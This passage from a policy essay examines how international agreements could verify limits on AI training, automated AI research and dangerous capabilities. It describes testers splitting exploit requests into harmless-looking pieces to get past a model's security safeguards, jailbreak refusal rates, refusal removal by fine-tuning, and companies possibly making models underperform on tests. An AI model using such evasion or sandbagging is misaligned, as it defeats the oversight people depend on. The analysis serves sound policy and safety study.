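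Limits on the links between groups of chips don't prevent training within a group. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, a group of 128 chips performs about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so the method could enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP but not MIRI's limit of 10^24.

Network taps would show more of what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes taps that log random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips, so that inspectors can compare them with the code the operator declared. Tapping the connections between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory, would be very difficult. Taps between servers are more practical but miss whatever happens inside each server. Inspectors would also have to make sure no significant data travelled by another route.

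The operator could still declare false code to match the false data. To catch this, inspectors can pick pieces of the declared work at random, repeat them and compare the results. If a fraction f of the pieces is false, the chance of finding at least one false piece among n is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the pieces are false, repeating 300 of them gives a 95% chance of detection, however large the cluster is. But sampling tests only the work that the operator declared, so inspectors still need the balance of chip-hours to show that nothing else ran. They also need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

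### Chips that report on themselves

If a chip could keep a trustworthy record of its own work, inspectors would need fewer meters and visits. In hardware attestation, the chip signs such a record with a secret key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes meters that would count clock cycles or other signs of activity, and secure areas of the chip that could confirm facts about a job without revealing the customer's code or data.

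Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that H100s already contain counters for FLOP and data traffic, but their designers meant them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by maturity, and the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, while secure on-chip meters still need research and development.

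Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for checking past work, because nobody could alter large numbers of chips unnoticed. A promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, since an operator that no longer cares about being caught could otherwise remove the controls.

Experts disagree widely about whether such chips could withstand a hostile state. Estimates in a brief by the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In November 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the necessary tamper-resistant circuits and firmware did not yet exist. They also cite a 2026 study of zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to let an operator prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In that study a "hollow" model could pass a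 proof meant to confirm real inference while using few resources.

### Training across several sites

A developer can divide a training run among several data centres. The traffic between them is an obstacle, but engineers have found ways to reduce it. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind let each group of chips train its own copy of a small model for hundreds of steps before the groups combined their changes, which cut communication about 500-fold. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, with up to 112 H100s on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, several thousand times less than a run of Astra's size.

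Large companies can train one model across distant data centres by linking them with private fibre lines instead of the internet. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work as one system. A secret project might have to rely on ordinary internet connections, over which the published training runs have been far smaller.

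These methods weaken limits on links. At 22 hours per exchange, the developer in the example above would need about five years to exchange corrections 2,000 times, rather than a million. If the developer also compressed each exchange to a tenth of its size, they would take about six months in total. Inspectors would have to tighten the limit as methods improved, until it began to interfere with serving customers.

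Spreading a run across many sites also makes hidden clusters harder to find. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could match the cluster of 100,000, but each would use only about 5 megawatts, half the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable. Known sites are less of a problem, because the chips at each one still go through the training cycle, which a current probe should detect. Inspectors would then have to recognise that several sites were working on the same run. Ten companies in different countries could each declare a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is legal under a limit of 10^26, and combine the results into a single run that exceeds the limit.

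### Assurance and secrecy

Almost every method described so far would also reveal information to inspectors that the agreement does not cover. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. In War on the Rocks' summary of their argument, a state has to reveal enough to convince a rival that it is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and spies cannot show whether the state is complying, and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden activities go on side by side.

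An inspector who asks how many chips a large AI cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national-security work. A probe that can recognise training might also help a rival steal the model. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used power draw and similar physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and even users' text.

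A 2026 War on the Rocks article proposed a design rule for this problem called filterability. Under this rule, the monitoring system's technology and institutions should both separate the answer about compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nuclear engineers have built prototypes along these lines, called information barriers, which measure a warhead out of the inspectors' sight and show them only a green or red light. An AI version might be a sealed meter that reports only whether it has detected training.

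Some of the power experiments suggest that crude recordings can be enough to classify a cluster's work. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the number of measurements 256-fold, and the software for whole data centres needs only two readings a second. A spy should also learn less about the model from cruder recordings, although somebody would have to test how much less before a government relied on this protection.

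Optimists reply that technology is easing the conflict between assurance and secrecy. Commercial satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis can show what is happening at a site without anybody entering it. The United Nations brief adds meters that report only energy use and communication patterns, chips that let two parties run an agreed program on each other's secret data, and neutral data centres that rivals would build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful because physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But those inspections require the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse.

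War on the Rocks accepts that the new instruments help, but argues that better analysis also extracts more secrets from the same data. A long series of compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and records of failed chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better AI. The article concedes that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile state.

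False alarms make the optimists' position harder to defend. The sealed meter reveals very little when it reports no violation, but an alarm has to be investigated, and investigators need the access that the meter was meant to avoid. If alarms are frequent, the inspected state will have to open its buildings often or refuse so often that the alarms lose their meaning. Governments could keep secret work in separate buildings that inspectors never enter, but they would then have to agree on how many chips those buildings may hold.

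### Results on distinctness and countability

| Test | Known clusters, with access for inspectors | Undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctness | Good in small experiments for ordinary training, even when disguised. Untested on a real data centre, and doubtful for reinforcement learning. | Good for large buildings. Weak below about 10 megawatts, where a data centre is hard to tell from other buildings. |
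| Countability | Good for chips and chip-hours. Weak for FLOP from power use alone, and better if inspectors can also repeat the declared work. Impossible for copies of weights. | Weak. Public estimates of the world's chips are uncertain by far more than 1%, and 1% is enough for a frontier training run. |

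## Automated AI research as the step to restrict

Instruments that detect training would miss much of automated AI research, the work that developers now find most worrying. The research still requires training runs, but much of the rest consists of a model generating text, such as code, experiment plans and notes on results. A probe on a chip's power cable could not distinguish this work from other inference.

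### Why attention has moved from the training run

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison's list of signatories includes Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow the work later, because no company or country could do so alone. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

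In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The same month, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, published a paper on the danger of automated AI research. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months.

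Those who would restrict automated AI research worry about a feedback loop. If a developer takes six months to produce a new generation of models, and each generation shortens the work on the next by 20%, ten generations take about 27 months instead of 60. The loop could weaken, because good ideas may become harder to find and experiments need chips no matter how quickly an agent proposes them.

Faster research would also undermine limits on the size of training runs. If training efficiency triples annually, the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP run falls below 10^24 FLOP in 4.2 years. If AI doubled the pace at which training methods improve, this would take 2.1 years.

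### From assistance to full automation

Developers use the word "automated" for very different amounts of help. These four levels are adapted from the stages in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Answers questions and writes short pieces of code | Do the research and use what helps |
| Delegation | Writes whole programs or runs experiments for hours | Choose the tasks and check the results |
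| Supervised leadership | Plans and carries out most of a project | Set the goals and step in when needed |
| Full automation | Designs and trains its own successor | Nothing that the process depends on |

Researchers call full automation of AI research recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it has not reached that point. In a September post, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so their errors of judgement affect these figures. The 26% is also a share of the work rather than of the progress, and Claude may have led the easier tasks.

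OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, which puts the intern at the level of delegation.

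Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report's employee survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. In informal polls in October, employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model as without AI.

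METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and measured results instead of impressions. Its main finding, published on 5 November, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If the 80% is right, scores would have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself.

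A company that is twice as fast can employ people who are 12 times as productive. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

With s = 12, the company doubles its speed when p is about 55%. The remaining 45% of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, then takes up most of the time.

METR's figure has weaknesses too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the evidence properly, because before publication Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one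 of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a road map. A regulator would need the same information to restrict automated research.

Released models also show progress only after a delay. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's later figure was higher because it included newer models that only Anthropic was using.

### One coding agent, two customers

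Suppose a bank's program for checking payments takes six hours a night. A coding agent, a model that can write, run and correct programs over many steps, finds that the program sits idle whenever it waits for data from storage. The agent rewrites it to fetch the next batch while it processes the current one, which cuts the job to four hours. An AI developer then gives the same agent a training pipeline, the software that feeds data to the chips during a training run. The agent finds and fixes the same fault. The chips now sustain 40% of their top speed instead of 35%, so every later training run on that cluster does about 14% more computation per day.

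On both days, a data centre ran the same weights for a paying customer. An inspector would have to read the text to know which job was AI research. Even that might not be enough if, for example, the agent wrote its repair as a general-purpose library that both the bank and the AI developer would install.

The amount of computing doesn't help identify automated AI research either. A model with 400 billion weights uses about 8 × 10^18 FLOP to write 10 million tokens. It could do that 125,000 times before reaching MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run. The research produces a small file or just an idea, which a researcher can remember and explain to a colleague.

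Amodei suggested the SALT negotiations, in which the superpowers limited their missiles, as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites count missiles, and that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one serving customers. The second objection overstates the difficulty for ordinary training, which inspectors could probably recognise with a probe on the power cable, but it is fair for a research agent, whose work does look like serving customers from outside.

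### Rules that spare auditors a judgement

Some proposals avoid the question of what a piece of work is for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, starts with a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers. It then offers longer-lasting rules, each of which requires auditors with extensive access to the companies:

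| Rule | What auditors check | What they need not judge |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of a company's compute serves outside customers, and at least 25% goes to published safety research | Who received the output, and whether the company published its safety work | What the company's other research is about, or whether its published research improves safety or capability |
| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | The age of the model, and whether the work is AI research | How capable the model is |
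| A company may cause no more than a set amount of existential risk, for example 1% per month | Everything that affects the risk | Nothing |

Under the 70% and 25% rule, a company with a million accelerators would use 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for published safety research. It could use the other 50,000 for anything, including training. At 400 trillion FLOP per second each, those 50,000 would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. If the company's computing capacity doubled every year, the unrestricted 5% would equal 40% of the original total after three years. Governments would therefore have to keep adjusting the shares, and AI Futures Project wants them to measure the capability of the companies' models for that purpose.

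AI Futures Project acknowledges several loopholes. A friendly firm could pose as a customer, use an AI company's model to generate training data and send the data back. The AI company could also train on its customers' conversations. The proposal would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and auditors would have to check both. Unless the ban also covered code, two developers could use each other's models for research and count each other as outside customers. During a full pause, a company might stockpile training data for later, and its engineers could keep making inference cheaper. A company might also make its models underperform in the tests that determine the shares, although AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

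The nine-month rule would have a larger effect when progress is fast. If models improve at twice the earlier rate, a nine-month-old model is behind by what would once have been 18 months of progress. Companies would also release many models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give outsiders time to find problems. But auditors would still have to distinguish the bank's software from the training pipeline, because the bank could use the newest agent and the AI developer's researchers could not. AI Futures Project considers this "doable with some iteration".

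Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve future ones, and committed Anthropic to 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If, as he supposes, six more generations follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, since researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic's promise also covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities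 of future AI models", so an outside evaluator would have to decide what each project was aimed at.

A cap on risk would address the danger directly and allow fast progress wherever it was safe, but it depends on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. AI Futures Project calls 1% a month "enormously high". It suggests the figure because, in its example, full speed would lead to a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and a well-run cap might reduce that to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use inflated ones to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is harder to abuse in that way.

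### Waiting for a threshold

In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a rule that would take effect only once automation became dangerous. Governments would first specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, for example into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This resembles AI Futures Project's compute shares, except that companies could work freely until they reached the threshold.

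Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they want measures that have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small, do not slow the spread of existing AI, and do not put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.

A threshold of this kind needs a measure, and outsiders have very little data. Fist and colleagues ask companies to publish how much of their research they have automated, but would keep this voluntary and reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the government confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

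Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy contains one for a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra read METR's November report and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. Cotra works at METR but was not describing her own investigation. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis later. If the threshold were in law, a company and its regulator could disagree for months about whether it had been crossed while the research continued.

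### Verifying a ban on research

Governments might instead prohibit some research altogether, whether people or AI systems carry it out. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leaves open what they should prohibit and asks how they could check. He lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by target:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
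| Declared organisations that could do forbidden research | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods, classifying what models write, running only approved models |
| The spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of models that can do AI research, keeping methods secret |

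Some of these have long precedents. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives financial whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other precedents are discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none ever has. Publishers have tried for decades to restrict what people can run on their own devices, with poor results.

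Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be most effective against covert projects, and automated review to work best in declared organisations. An AI reviewer could read all the code and report only violations, which would protect most trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the reviewer saw everything and that nobody had tricked it. A government could also misuse the same tools to spy on researchers or suppress legitimate work.

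Secret data centres are the hardest problem, because research can need very few chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations with less than the equivalent of 8 H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s would take about three and a half days to do that much calculation and would cost roughly $2,000 to rent for that time. MIRI's draft treaty would allow clusters of 16 H100s without monitoring.

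The finding is alarming, but it measures the share of innovations, not the share of progress they produced, and the most valuable ones may have needed more computing power. Scher also reports, citing people in the industry, that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, so developers need larger experiments to find the promising ones. Gundlach and colleagues likewise argue that some methods help mainly in large runs. A secret laboratory with a few chips could therefore collect many plausible ideas without learning which would improve a frontier model.

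A covert group that wanted to test its ideas on a large declared cluster would have to submit its training code, and inspectors could review the code for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This check would fail if the group also had a large secret cluster. Specialists still disagree about how much a shortage of compute would hold back automated research. METR saw no evidence that major bottlenecks would stop Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic has enormous computing capacity.

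Timing matters more for this ban than for a limit on chips. Scher puts the number of people with relevant skills in the tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. He guesses that making their research a crime would reduce effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. Once AI systems can do the research, however, a covert project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model's weights. Such a system could work for an evader undeterred by the threat of prison, and the authorities could not rely on it to inform them.

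### Safety research or capability research?

Most advocates of restraint want safety research to continue, and many want more of it. Amodei argues that an extra year or two would be valuable because developers could use it to study current models and make them safer. A ban on all AI help with AI research would slow this safety research too. Governments can close reprocessing plants without hindering research on reactor safety, but AI safety research uses the same models, and often the same experiments, as research that makes AI more capable.

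A single discovery can also advance both safety and capability. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They hoped it would help with goals that are hard to write down, and an auditor could reasonably have approved it as safety research. OpenAI later used the method to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, and the commercial race that followed sped up the field. Future projects will be no easier to classify. OpenAI says the automated researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 should "further progress on deep learning and alignment", so the same system would serve both capability and safety.

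AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their own work than regulators do and most projects mix the two. Its requirement to publish is meant to make the distinction unnecessary. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do it.

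Publishing everything, however, might discourage researchers from testing safety methods on a company's most advanced code, since that code would become public. The results would then be less relevant to the systems that matter most. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5% share, letting companies conceal details such as a model's architecture, and raising the share to 25% if the arrangement works.

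The rule would also spread any capability discoveries that emerged, including to countries that had not accepted any limits. AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that the safety research would advance capability as much as devoting another 5% of the company's compute to capability research, doubling the effective amount from 5% to 10%. As an alternative to publication, it suggests letting auditors inspect unpublished safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from it, but this would bring back the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

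### Results on the five tests

| Test | Result for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Distinctness | Weak. The work is mostly inference, on models that also serve customers, and differs from other programming mainly in its purpose. |
| Countability | Partial for the compute that a company gives to customers or publishes, and for the age of its models. Poor for code and ideas. |
| Dispensability | Good for people who are content with existing models. Poor for safety researchers who need the same tools, and for anyone waiting for better models. |
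| Meaningful threshold | Possible at full automation, when the supply of human researchers no longer limits progress. The approach is gradual, and nobody has an agreed way to measure it. |
| Warning time | Minutes to move an agent from permitted work to research. Days to months before the results reach a new model, if it needs a large training run. |

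## Is a dangerous AI system a different thing from a commercial one?

Governments can't easily separate AI research from other programming, because the same agents do both. Their task would be easier if a dangerous model were a different product from the ones that companies sell, because they could then look for the step that makes it different. Many writers doubt that there is such a difference. Their reasoning, a continuum argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

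1. Dangerous abilities rise with general ability.
2. General ability is what customers buy.
3. Therefore no step in production makes only the dangerous product.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that "no narrow capability or 'mode'" separates peaceful from harmful AI. The same system could help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They contrast this with the "hard lines" of nuclear technology, saying that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose. This overstates the contrast, since France recycles plutonium in power stations.

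The conclusion follows only if we also assume that a developer has no practical way to remove the dangerous abilities from a model after making it, or to stop at a level below the one where they appear.

### Does danger follow general ability?

Computer security provides the best evidence, because a test can show clearly whether an attack worked. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. They write that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements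 in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute independently found Mythos Preview more capable than earlier models, and noted that two years before, the best models could barely complete beginners' security tasks.

The researcher Beren doubts Anthropic's explanation and suspects, in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic used reinforcement learning aimed specifically at security. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as the first model it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. If targeted training produces most of the danger, governments might be able to restrict that training and leave the rest alone. A developer could find out whether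 it does by training two copies of a model, one without any security tasks, and comparing them. But a ban on security training would also hurt defenders, who have to find flaws before they can fix them.

Dangerous skills do not all improve together. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, and saw no sign that it searched better than earlier tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models contains a similar split:

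| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Targets in the same test on which it took over the program's control flow | 4 | 17 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox | 131 | 245 |

The first premise therefore holds over several years, but only loosely from one model to the next. A regulator who knew only a model's general test scores could badly misjudge how well it writes exploits.

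### One model with two levels of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model as two commercial products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted people and organisations. A probe monitors Fable's internal activity for signs that a conversation concerns computer security, and passes suspicious conversations to a second model that either blocks them or lets them through. When a conversation is blocked, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The filters triggered consistently in the security tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

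The filters block only part of the skill of finding software flaws. Fable may search source code, the readable form of a program that its owner normally has, but not compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work from those. Filters on the earlier Fable 5 also covered biology, chemistry, distillation and requests to build cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI.

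The second premise is therefore too simple. Customers buy a lot of general ability, but many evidently don't need the ability to write exploits, and Anthropic can sell them a product without it. However, the two products share every production step up to the finished weights, and Anthropic could turn Fable into Mythos by changing the settings on its own servers. The American government did not treat the filtered version as a separate case in June. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to both models.

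OpenAI builds more of the separation into the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and its first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its training includes practice in refusing. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Separate filters would have had to catch the other 8.5%.

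Figures for the previous generation indicate how much depends on each layer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions responded to requests for advanced security work:

| Version | How it differs | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The standard product | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders | No external filters | 2% |
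| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Further training | 95% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and to perform better on certain tasks. The percentages measure only willingness to comply, so they do not show how much of the ability the standard model already had.

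Safeguards of either kind can also fail when an attacker hides their purpose. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits from Fable 5.1, which never produced a complete one by itself. But in ten sessions they split the job into requests that looked harmless, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility. In four of those sessions, they put together a working exploit, mostly from answers the safeguards permitted, with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable.

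### Armed forces as customers

Militaries use the same commercial models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had just announced Claude Gov, a set of models adapted for national-security agencies. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. In February 2026 Dario Amodei said publicly that the department and other agencies were using Claude for purposes including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

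That statement was part of a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. They were arguing over terms because no step in making Claude had limited it to civilian work.

An army can also take a model without its developer's consent. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described an intelligence tool called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta had published the model under terms that forbade military use. If the records averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would have taken about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than three hours on a single H100. The work illustrates how little a published commercial model can differ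 from a military version of it, though it does not prove that the Chinese army used ChatBIT or that the tool was any good.

### Systems that might be different in kind

Some scientific and military systems are different from commercial language models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and can't write a program or plan a project. A drone that follows a vehicle needs an image-recognition model small enough to run on board. Governments could stop all frontier development and still have both systems, but stopping it would not make them safer from such drones.

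Narrow systems can be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at an American drug-discovery company changed a molecule-designing program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make them. But the program had no general ability, so danger can also appear outside the scale that the continuum argument describes.

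In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI systems are unacceptable when they are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. AlphaFold has only the last of these properties, and a self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but not general. Under his proposal, such products could continue, and regulation would become stricter as a system combined more of the three properties. He would back this up with caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model.

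Aguirre's distinction was easier to apply when the main commercial product was a chatbot. Customers now pay for coding agents because they work for hours without help, across many kinds of task. The combination of traits he describes is still a better description of the danger than size alone, but commercial products are getting closer to it. His caps also would not have stopped Astra, if its training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

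Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical separation in February 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. They hope this design would preserve most of the scientific value of AI. They blame the tendency to pursue goals partly on training methods such as reinforcement learning, so a different training process would produce a different product. This difference in training is close to the separable step that governments would like to have.

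But a short program can turn a question-answering system into an agent. The program queries the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, reports the result and repeats the process. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that a Scientist AI could also serve as a guard, estimating whether another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if so. Such a guard helps only if the owner wants one. A system without goals can also help a terrorist by accurately answering a question about a pathogen.

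A third way to draw the line is by what the developer is trying to build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among others, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. A hospital that wants help with its letters or a bank that wants its software repaired does not need such a system. But developers expect to reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving the products they already sell, so an inspector would see the same kind of training run whether the developer was aiming for superintelligence or for an ordinary commercial product.

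### Taking out the dangerous knowledge

If dangerous and commercial models can't be told apart during production, developers may still be able to make the commercial ones permanently harmless. Backers of denatured plutonium hoped for something similar, but found that every practical blend could still explode.

Refusals and filters don't meet this standard once somebody has the weights. Anyone with a copy can leave out the filters and train the refusals away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), citing the AI Security Institute, reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove the refusals. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model should last longer, and researchers have tried several ways to do it.

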